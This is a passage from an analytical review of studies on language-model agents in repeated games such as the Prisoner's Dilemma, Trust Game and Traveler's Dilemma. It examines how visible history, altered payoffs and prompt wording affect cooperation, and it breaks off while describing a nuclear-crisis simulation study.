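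In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each contributed point returns only half a point to its contributor, but everyone ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims are equal, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise both get the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

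### Cooperation at two rounds and at eighty

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with two visible rounds and with eighty.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
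| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100.0 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |

In the 18 settings that Liu and colleagues call "memory cursed", cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of 39. In the other ten, it stayed above 90 per cent at every history length from two rounds up. The fall often began early. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with three rounds of history, but only 36.2 per cent with five. Five rounds take up only five short lines, so difficulty with long prompts is unlikely to explain this drop.

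With no history, most models rarely cooperated. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 2.7 per cent of its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in all of them at a history length of one. Past moves cannot fully explain this jump, because Gemma must also have cooperated in round 1, which has no past moves at either setting. The cause may be the sentence in the prompt about how many past rounds the player can see.

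Cooperation depended more on the game than on the model. Five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while only Qwen did so in the Trust Game. Memorisation would predict this, since the Prisoner's Dilemma is by far the more famous game, but the games' different incentives could also explain it. Separating the two explanations would require testing a familiar game with altered payoffs. The perfect scores are also weak evidence that a model can withstand a history of defection, because if nobody defects, an 80-round record contains only cooperation.

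In the Traveler's Dilemma, the cooperation rate can exaggerate the change. Qwen's rate dropped by 81 percentage points, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, so it had mostly switched from claiming 5 to claiming 4.

Runs of the same setting often differed more as the visible history grew. For Llama-4-Scout in the Public Goods Game, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points with two visible rounds and 24.0 with eighty. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma with forty visible rounds, with a standard deviation of 46.6. One run near 100 per cent and two near 1 per cent would produce these figures, so probably none of the three runs was close to the average. Small early differences grow during a run, as they do for software agents, and according to *MEMO*, a paper on tournaments between language-model agents, interaction between agents amplifies them.

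Three runs are too few to estimate an average when results vary this much. For GPT-OSS-20B in the Public Goods Game with eighty visible rounds, Liu and colleagues report 5.2 per cent in their main results and 21.2 per cent as the baseline for a later experiment.

### How a fixed rule can produce the fall

Cooperation can collapse with a longer history even if the players follow the same rule. Suppose two players always cooperate when they see no defection, and otherwise cooperate at random half the time. A single accidental defection then starts a spell of random play, which ends only when both players happen to cooperate for as many rounds in a row as they can see. Both cooperate in a quarter of the random rounds, so if they see the last L rounds, the average wait is (4^L − 1)/0.75 rounds. This is 20 rounds when L is 2, 84 when it is 3, and 1,364 when it is 5. In a 500-round game, players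 who see two rounds would recover many times, while players who see five would usually not recover at all.

The models' real rules are unknown and surely more complicated, but GPT-OSS-20B's sharp drop between three and five rounds is consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which a stray defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps both in the prompt for many rounds, making further retaliation more likely. This resembles self-conditioning, except that a defection is not necessarily an error. The mechanism also explains the spread between runs, since chance determines when the first defection occurs.

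### Replacing the record with a better one

If the content of the record causes the fall, changing the content should reverse it even when the prompt is just as long. Liu and colleagues tested this with five models in the Trust Game. The players always saw 80 rounds, but only the most recent were real, and the older ones were invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the cooperation rates (in per cent) with those for ordinary histories.

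| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, then 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

Length alone cannot explain the fall, because the last two columns have equally long histories. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with two real rounds alone, so a longer history raised cooperation when its content was good. In these games, the content of the history causes the change, and length matters mainly because it determines how much of that content the players see.

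A variant in the Traveler's Dilemma supports the same conclusion. The invented rounds included mutual claims of 2 as well as mutual claims of 5, in proportions based on real play. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated about 100 per cent of the time with either record. This is better evidence of resilience than their perfect scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because here the record did contain defections.

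The benefit of the invented rounds disappeared quickly as the share of real rounds grew. With 40 invented and 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout fell back to 11.6 per cent. The real rounds always came last, so the models may have given them more weight because they were recent, which is reasonable when judging a partner.

However, this experiment cannot show that the models reason badly. Seventy-eight rounds of mutual cooperation are strong evidence of a cooperative partner, and a sensible agent would cooperate in response. A model that merely continued the pattern in the text would do the same. A further experiment could distinguish these explanations by stating in the prompt that the older rounds involved a different partner. An agent that draws conclusions about its current partner should then largely ignore those rounds, while one that continues the pattern would still follow them.

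### Short and long memories in the same game

When both players have the same history length, that length affects both how they respond to the record and what the record contains. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw eighty. Both faced the same sequence of moves, so any difference between them should come from how much of it they saw. In the Trust Game, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. But that agent was always Player 1, and the two players have different payoffs, so part of the gap may come from the role.

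The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all its players have the same payoffs. In groups of one short-memory and two long-memory GPT-OSS-20B agents, the short-memory agent contributed 37.7 per cent of the time and the long-memory agents 5.0 per cent. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma, and about 1 or less for the two Llama models.

The researchers say that long-memory agents spread distrust through the group, but this did not happen with every model. Groups of three Llama-4-Scout agents contributed 82.6 per cent of the time when all had short memories, and 90.1 per cent when two had long memories. The rate fell to 45.8 per cent only when all three had long memories, and runs varied widely around that average.

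### Removing the written reasoning

Liu and colleagues also ran the games with the models instructed to give only their move, without explanation. With eighty rounds visible, written reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation most in the Trust Game, from 100 per cent to 6.9 per cent. It lowered Gemma's most in the Traveler's Dilemma, from 100 per cent to 35.3 per cent.

Choosing each model's most affected game exaggerates the typical effect. Averaged over all 28 settings, cooperation fell from 77 to 50 per cent with reasoning as the memory grew from two to eighty rounds, and from 75 to 60 per cent without it. Removing the reasoning roughly halved the fall. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This change helped the two GPT-OSS models least, perhaps because OpenAI trained them to reason before they answer, and an instruction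 not to explain may not have stopped them.

Greater stability without reasoning does not imply better judgement. Many of the rates without reasoning are exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so the models were repeating one move. Gemma never contributed in the Public Goods Game, whether it saw two rounds or eighty, so its cooperation could not fall. In three of the four games, the cooperative move was labelled A0, so a preference for the first label would look like steady cooperation.

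The results for a history length of three rounds also look odd. Without reasoning, Gemma's contribution rate is 79.2 per cent at three rounds but zero at both two and five. Several other models' rates without reasoning also move close to their rates with reasoning at three rounds, then away again. A mistake in that part of the experiment seems more likely than a real effect of seeing exactly three rounds, though it would not affect the comparison between two and eighty rounds.

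### Forward-looking words and forward-looking training

Liu and colleagues think that models stop cooperating because a long history makes them reason less about the future. They counted forward-looking terms in the reasoning traces, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and compared them with terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". With eighty visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the total in the ten stable settings and 34 per cent in the others. In a separate count, GPT-OSS-20B used 57 per cent fewer words about cooperation with eighty rounds than with two, and slightly fewer about threat and betrayal. They conclude that cooperative intent fades and that suspicion does not grow.

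Word counts cannot show that the change in reasoning caused the change in behaviour. A model that is about to defect has less reason to write about cooperation, and one with many defections in its record has more of them to describe. The model might also have made the same choice whatever it wrote in the trace. At round 500, with eighty rounds visible, one GPT-OSS-20B trace contained only the previous round's line and the same move again. The model appears to have copied the line, though it may also have settled on permanent defection and seen no need to write more.

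A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, training it further on 1,751 forward-looking reasoning traces that other models had written in the Public Goods Game. With eighty visible rounds, fine-tuning raised the model's cooperation in that game from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Cooperation also rose in three games absent from the training data: from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the Trust Game, and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

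The researchers take the transfer as evidence that the model had not just memorised which label to choose. Two of the three games cannot support this conclusion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, the cooperative move had the label A0, as it did in the training game, so a model that had simply learned to answer A0 would have scored 100 per cent in both. (The main text gives different labels for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the prompts and rules in the appendix use A0 and A1.)

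The Traveler's Dilemma tests whether the tuned model had memorised a label, because cooperation there means choosing A3, while A0 is the lowest claim. A memorised label would have made the model less cooperative, but it became much more cooperative. The transfer was not fully reliable, because at some history lengths 12 to 25 per cent of runs still collapsed into low claims.

The researchers selected training traces for their reasoning, not their moves, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to think about the future, or simply to prefer the cooperative move. Training a second copy on cooperative traces without forward-looking reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. The tuned model also played only against copies of itself. Its near-perfect cooperation at every history length could mean that it no longer responds to history, in which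 case a partner who always defects could exploit it indefinitely.

### Other models and other games

The Memory Curse experiments included no closed model and nothing larger than GPT-OSS-120B, so they do not show how the strongest models behave. The closest replication, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), is by largely the same team and tested even smaller models. It used seven model families with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in 200-round games, with 2 or 40 visible rounds. Each family had a base version trained mainly to predict text, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards.

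Across six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 points in the base versions, 8.1 in those tuned on demonstrations and 10.9 in the most heavily trained. All fourteen tuned versions cooperated less with the longer history. The Memory Curse experiments found a larger average drop of 24 points between the same two history lengths, but they used different games and models.

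The small decline in cooperation among the base versions is only weak evidence against memorisation. They had already learned from vast amounts of text, presumably including much about these games, so a decline caused by memorisation might be expected to appear in them too. But three of the seven contributed more than 98 per cent of the time in the public goods game, whatever the payoffs, and a model that almost always gives the same answer will not show a memory effect even if it has memorised a lot.

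In an independent experiment, cooperation fell steeply when agents saw even a very short record of past encounters. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where they moved around and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each agent had a personality profile in its prompt. Cooperation was 90 per cent when agents had no record of past encounters, 26 per cent when they saw one encounter with each neighbour, and 8 per cent when they saw three. Without the personality profiles, however, the agents broadly continued to cooperate. The same model with the same length of memory can therefore behave very differently depending on the rest of its prompt.

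More history can also have the opposite effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured how often agents did favours for each other in a shared task. With full history, the rate rose from 71 to 87.5 per cent for a Gemini model, fell slightly for a GPT model and barely changed for a DeepSeek model. In an experiment that *Coopshift* cites, people cooperated most when they saw an intermediate number of past encounters, so human behaviour does not provide a simple standard either.

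### Was defecting a mistake?

Falling cooperation counts as temporal instability only if the task does not call for it, and a partner who always defects plainly gives a model reason to cooperate less. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against such a partner. From round 14, they either deleted the records of its defections or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation did not recover. It fell by 5.1 points after the deletion, compared with 5.4 points in games with an untouched history.

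Monoli and colleagues interpret this as a habit of retaliation that continues after the evidence for it is gone. But the partner was still defecting, so low cooperation was the right response. The result also fits the Trust Game experiment with invented rounds, because 78 rounds of cooperation give a model a positive reason to trust its partner, which deleting bad records does not.

The Memory Curse games are harder to judge because both players could have done better. After a long run of mutual defection, defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect again. But the agents were prompted to seek the highest total payoff in the long run. In the Trust Game, trying to restore cooperation loses a player 2 or 4 points, while lasting mutual cooperation would earn 6 extra points per round, or 594 over an expected 99 further rounds. Even a 4-point loss is worth risking if the chance of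 success is above 0.7 per cent. An agent that never tries is probably playing badly, although eighty rounds of defection are a good reason to expect failure.

In a cleaner test, the history should not affect a player who cares only about points. *Coopshift* includes a public goods decision with a prompt stating that the current round is the last, so keeping the point always earns more, whatever the others did before. Showing the models records of past play still lowered their contributions by an average of 15.7 points in the versions tuned on demonstrations and 12.0 points in those trained further. With only seven families of models, the standard errors are about 8 and 12 points, so neither effect is clearly distinguishable from chance. A player who cares about fairness might also contribute less after seeing others hold back, even in a final round.

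## Familiar games with changed payoffs and labels

Counterfactual variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma can help show whether a model has worked out that cooperation is beneficial or is repeating claims about the game from its training data. A large tournament in 2025 kept the textbook payoffs, but its organisers argued that the models' play was still evidence of reasoning.

### A tournament with nearly 32,000 decisions

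In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of them pitted models from OpenAI and Google against ten hand-coded strategies, including tit for tat and Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The prompt included the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent.

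Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85.2 per cent of its moves when the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent, 76.8 per cent when it was 25 per cent, and 2.2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.6, 87.1 and 95.7 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros give three grounds for thinking that the models reasoned. The tournaments created situations that the literature does not cover, each company's models had a distinct style, and the models' written reasons referred to the time remaining and the opponent's likely strategy.

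The situations were new in some respects, but the payoffs were always the textbook ones. With these payoffs, as in the Memory Curse version of the game, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. Gemini's cooperation collapsed when the chance was below 0.5, so it did respond to the number in the prompt. However, it is also a standard textbook lesson that cooperation fails when the game is likely to end soon. A chance close to 0.5 would have tested whether Gemini had calculated the threshold or was only applying the general lesson.

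GPT-4o mini's cooperation rose when it should have fallen, but its strategy may not have changed. When a match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player that always opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will therefore cooperate more often when matches are short. The rise is consistent with a standard rule such as tit for tat.

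A distinct style could also be a learned habit. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each style by the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and a program could store these four probabilities and play by them without any reasoning. A memorised policy would produce a style that stays the same under all conditions, as GPT-4o mini's largely did. Gemini's large adjustment is better evidence of reasoning, though Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these settings only once.

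To analyse the written reasons, the researchers had two language models label a sample of 3,194. The labels recorded whether a reason mentioned the time remaining or the opponent's strategy, but not whether the reasoning was correct. In one example, Gemini played a generous version of tit for tat that forgives a tenth of defections. Gemini wrote that the match had a 25 per cent chance of ending and that the opponent seemed likely to defect, so it should defect too. Even if Gemini had just defected, cooperating for the rest of the match would have earned it an expected 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 for defecting throughout. Gemini could not know which strategy it faced, but it ignored the effect of its own move on the opponent's next one. Its reason mentioned both the time remaining and the opponent's strategy, but reached the textbook answer for a single round.

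Researchers could test whether the written reasons caused the moves by replacing a reason with a different one and checking whether the move changes. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* takes another approach, using an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters so that researchers can examine its internal activity while it plays against fixed strategies.

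### Swapping two payoffs

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues introduced the counterfactual method for language models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took tasks that models did well and changed one assumption, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did much worse on the changed tasks. A model that had learned the general procedure for adding should do almost as well in base 9, because the procedure is the same.

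Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to repeated games. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and ran Claude 3.7 and 4 both with and without extended thinking. The models played copies of themselves and four simple programs, for 16 rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 24 in Rock–Paper–Scissors. The main metrics were total points, the cooperation rate and "opponent comprehension", which is the earliest round after which a model earns at least as much as its opponent in 90 per cent of rounds. (Points per token and the share of invalid moves were also measured.)

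Opponent comprehension is a poor name for this metric. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects never earns less than the opponent in any round, and so gets a perfect score without understanding anything about the opponent.

The payoff variant turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, another well-known game. Two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter whose partner does not help is better off catching a hare. The reported totals imply that the researchers swapped the 4 and the 6 in their original payoffs:

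| Moves | Original payoff | Altered payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

In a single round of the altered game, defecting is no longer always the better move. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 6q + (1 − q) on average and defecting earns 4q + 2(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above one-third. Over 16 rounds against a partner who always cooperates, a model that follows a recalled rule to always defect earns 64 points, while one that cooperates earns 96.

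The literature on the Prisoner's Dilemma has two famous answers: always defect in a single round, and play tit for tat in a repeated game. Two tit-for-tat players earn 64 points each in the original game and the maximum of 96 in the altered one. The altered game can therefore expose a model that defects from habit, but not one that cooperates from habit. Swapping the 4 and the 2 in the original payoffs would expose the second kind, because two tit-for-tat players would then earn 32 points each, while two constant defectors would earn 64 each.

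### Results for the Prisoner's Dilemma

The headings of two tables in the published results appear to be swapped. The table headed as using new labels (Stag and Hare) with the original payoffs lists 96 points for many games between copies of the same model, but two players cannot average more than 64 points each under those payoffs. In the table headed as combining new labels with new payoffs, averages for such games never exceed 64. Swapping the headings makes all the totals possible, so the figures below assume this correction. They are average points in games between copies of the same model, taken over nine combinations of prompts with five games each.

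| Model | Original | New labels | New payoffs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 64.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 4 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 36.7 | 34.6 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 41.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.6 | 53.4 | 67.8 | 88.2 |

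Constant cooperation earns 64 points with the original payoffs and 96 with the new ones, while constant defection earns 32 with either.

New labels alone made little difference except to Mistral Large, which lost 8 points. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that new labels also made strong models much slower to understand simple opponents, but this finding probably rests on the same mix-up. One of the programs plays the equilibrium strategy for a single round, which under the original payoffs means always defecting. Under the new payoffs, the models earned about 43 points against it, which is what any strategy would earn on average against an opponent that cooperates at random a third of the time. The program therefore seems to have played that way, which would have left the models no pattern to recognise.

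The researchers take the near-perfect scores of Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama as a sign that these models respond to the underlying incentives. Playing tit for tat would produce the same scores. It would also explain why these models scored about 30 of a possible 32 points against the program that always defected, since they seem to have cooperated once or twice and then retaliated.

Claude 4 with thinking changed its behaviour most when the incentives changed, although it is one of the models the researchers call unstable. It mostly defected in the original game and often cooperated in the altered one. DeepSeek R1 kept defecting in most games under both sets of payoffs. This makes it the best candidate for a memorised habit of defection, although extreme caution would produce the same behaviour.

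Mistral Large's results fit memorisation best. Changing both the payoffs and the labels of the Prisoner's Dilemma produces the textbook Stag Hunt, which is also a famous game. Mistral earned 96 per cent of the maximum in the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma and 92 per cent in the textbook Stag Hunt. In the two variants that combined one game's labels with the other's payoffs, it earned only 83 and 71 per cent. Claude 4 without thinking had a similar but weaker pattern.

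Scores also varied more between runs in the altered game, but this is not in itself a sign of recall. The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, and the first few moves can determine which one a pair of players settles into. Claude 3.5, for example, averaged 59.2 points against a version of tit for tat, with a standard deviation of 33.6. Two games at 96 points and three near 35 would produce these figures.

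The games against a program that alternated between defecting and cooperating are more revealing. In the original game, the best reply is to defect every time, which earns 64 points. DeepSeek R1 averaged more than 61, and the researchers attribute such scores to models recognising the pattern. But a model that always defected would score as well without recognising it. With the new payoffs, constant defection earns 48 points and matching the alternation earns 64. The models averaged between 44 and 54, so none of them consistently matched a pattern that repeats every two rounds. At least some of their success in the original game therefore came from a strategy that did not require noticing the pattern.

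### Results for Rock–Paper–Scissors

The textbook strategy for Rock–Paper–Scissors is to play each move at random a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs so that Paper beating Rock scored 3 points instead of 1. With these payoffs, the correct strategy is to play Scissors 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each, at random. Against an opponent who always plays Paper, the textbook strategy loses an average of two-thirds of a point per round, or 16 points over 24 rounds. The correct strategy breaks even on average against any opponent.

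Many models continued to play the three moves about equally often. Recall of the textbook strategy would produce this pattern, but equal shares are also a natural choice for a player who cannot work out the correct ones. Their total scores were near zero, but this does not show which strategy they used, because two copies of a model will average zero whether both use the textbook strategy or both use the correct one.

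Another variant reversed the rules, so that Scissors beat Rock, Rock beat Paper and Paper beat Scissors. This game is as hard as the original. Scissors now wins every round against an opponent who always plays Rock, and a model that still follows the old rules plays Paper and loses every round. Claude 3.7 and 4 remained fairly stable under this change. Mistral Large, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek R1, adapted more slowly and less consistently.

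### Why a failed variant is hard to interpret

A changed game may also be harder. Playing each move a third of the time requires no calculation, while finding the 60 per cent share for Scissors means solving equations. Matching an alternating opponent requires predicting its next move, while constant defection requires no prediction. To separate difficulty from familiarity, researchers could add an invented game with meaningless labels and the same mathematical structure as the original. Because the two games are equally difficult, a model that does well at the original but fails at the invented one has trouble with unfamiliarity.

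New labels can also cause a model to misread the rules. If Rock beats Paper in the prompt, the model may assume the usual rule and reason correctly from that instead. Asking it what each player earns for every combination of moves would detect this. Wu and colleagues included such comprehension checks in their 2023 experiments. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) divides such tasks into stages, from identifying what causes what to reasoning about the change, which can help locate where a model fails.

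A model that understands the new rules but still gives the original game's answer may have recalled that answer, or it may have calculated it with a method that only works for the original game. Success on a variant is equally ambiguous when a stock rule happens to give the right answer, as tit for tat does in the Stag Hunt. A better test would change one payoff in small steps. A model that calculates should switch strategy near the point where the best choice changes, whereas one that recalls should switch elsewhere or not at all.

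Some researchers try to prevent recall by disguising a game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game and labels its moves blue and yellow. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recodes the moves of Rock–Paper–Scissors but keeps the payoffs. These disguises remove the effects of familiar words, but a model could still recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs. Good play in a disguised game therefore does not show that the model calculated its strategy.

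### Changes that should not matter

A counterfactual test also needs a baseline for how much behaviour changes when the wording changes but the game does not. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each agent's prompt included a short persona describing a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote the same persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

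When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with bullet points than with a paragraph. The gap was about 77 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the paragraph. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest possible difference, and the model must have almost always defected with the table and almost always cooperated with the paragraph.

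These gaps are larger than most effects that researchers attribute to memorisation. If a variant with new payoffs also changes the layout or wording of the prompt, the layout alone could account for a change in cooperation. Researchers therefore need to test each version in several equivalent wordings, and the difference between versions has to be larger than the differences among wordings of the same version.

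Ye and colleagues also varied how the prompt recorded past rounds. Most of these changes shifted cooperation by less than 10 percentage points and payoffs by less than 0.2 points per round. This suggests that the layout of the record has little to do with the effects of history length in repeated games. But the test used the paragraph persona, with which copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated at least 76 per cent of the time. Layout may make little difference when the record contains mostly cooperation, so a record with many defections would be a stricter test.

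*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested similar changes on twelve small open-weight models. Changes in presentation had a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of those effects were large. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Changes to what the agents were told, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

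### Tests in which recall and calculation give different answers

Bin Tareaf also designed variants in which following the well-known result is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the variant, the second player receives 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting earns more than accepting any offer below 40. A model that recalls human behaviour should accept offers of 33 and 37, whereas one that calculates should reject them.

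In an earlier version of the test, one copy of a model made the offers and another answered them, and most models never faced an offer in the range that mattered. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, many times each. Only a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1, the one model trained for reasoning, had the right threshold. Its rejection rate was above 95 per cent for offers of up to 37, and it accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human threshold.

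Qwen3-32B's threshold is good evidence of recall, though a model that compared each offer with 40 and tolerated small losses would make the same choices. Raising the payment for rejection to 50 would help separate these explanations, since a recalled threshold would stay near a third while a calculated one would rise. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting paid 40. Two other models rejected nearly everything even in the ordinary game, where accepting always pays. Their average rejection rate in the variant would therefore look like a sensible response to the new payoffs, so the average alone is not enough to judge a model's reasoning.

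Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating was better whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. In the ordinary game, defecting at the end makes sense because the other player can no longer retaliate, and people also defect more in the last round. With the changed payoffs, it only loses points. A remembered pattern of last-round defection explains this sudden change after nine rounds of cooperation, while accumulated errors and the length of the text do not. Three of the ten models tested defected in the final round with no incentive to do so.

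Asking the models whether they recognised the experiments could not replace these tests, because the models' answers did not predict their behaviour. The tests do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave. Bin Tareaf used only models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the newest models Georgousis and colleagues tested were versions of Claude 4.

Bin Tareaf initially mistook an effect of list order for memorisation. In a naming game, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each proposed one of ten names, with a reward for matching. Human groups and simple simulations need many meetings to settle on a shared name. In five of the models, the agents agreed from the first meeting, which Bin Tareaf took as recall of published experiments. But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order and chosen the first. When each agent received its own shuffled list,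 those models needed 75 to 129 meetings to establish a shared name, up from 50, the minimum the test could detect. They still settled on the same name in the end, so they did share a preference for it, but the instant agreement had depended on its position in the list.

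## Crisis simulations with and without a deadline

In one altered Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen3-32B defected in the last round even though defecting was no longer to its advantage. But a known last round is usually a good reason to behave differently. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play leaders in simulated nuclear crises, some with a deadline and some without. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one.

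### How a turn works

Each pair of models (the third was Gemini 3 Flash) met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. This made 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads, and the other has a larger army. A turn has three phases, and the text from each phase goes into the prompt for the next:

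- Reflection: the model judges whether the opponent's past signals matched its actions, and rates its own ability to forecast.
- Forecast: the model predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence.
- Decision: the model chooses a public signal and a private action, which may differ, and explains how the action relates to its forecast.

Both sides choose at the same time from 30 options. The models see only a description of each option, but the program also gives it a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All-out conventional war is 100, and a limited nuclear strike is 450. The side that picks the higher-valued option gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points ends the game. The rules therefore reward escalation, although nuclear actions also wear down both sides' forces and carry a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an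 accident that raises the action by one to three steps.

The players' memory is designed to fade. The prompt lists the opponent's signals and actions for the last five turns. If the opponent went far beyond its signal with a nuclear action, that event stays in the prompt for longer, with a stated strength that falls by about 15 per cent per turn, to about 20 per cent after ten turns. So if a model stops reacting to an event, the event may no longer be in its prompt. The five-turn list covered less than a quarter of an average open-ended game (21.6 turns) but almost half of an average deadline game (11.1 turns). However, according to another part of the appendix, both sides see the complete history, so it is unclear what happened to older turns.

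### A handful of games behind each percentage

The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model. The mean action is the average value of the options a model chose.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Mean action, open-ended | Mean action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
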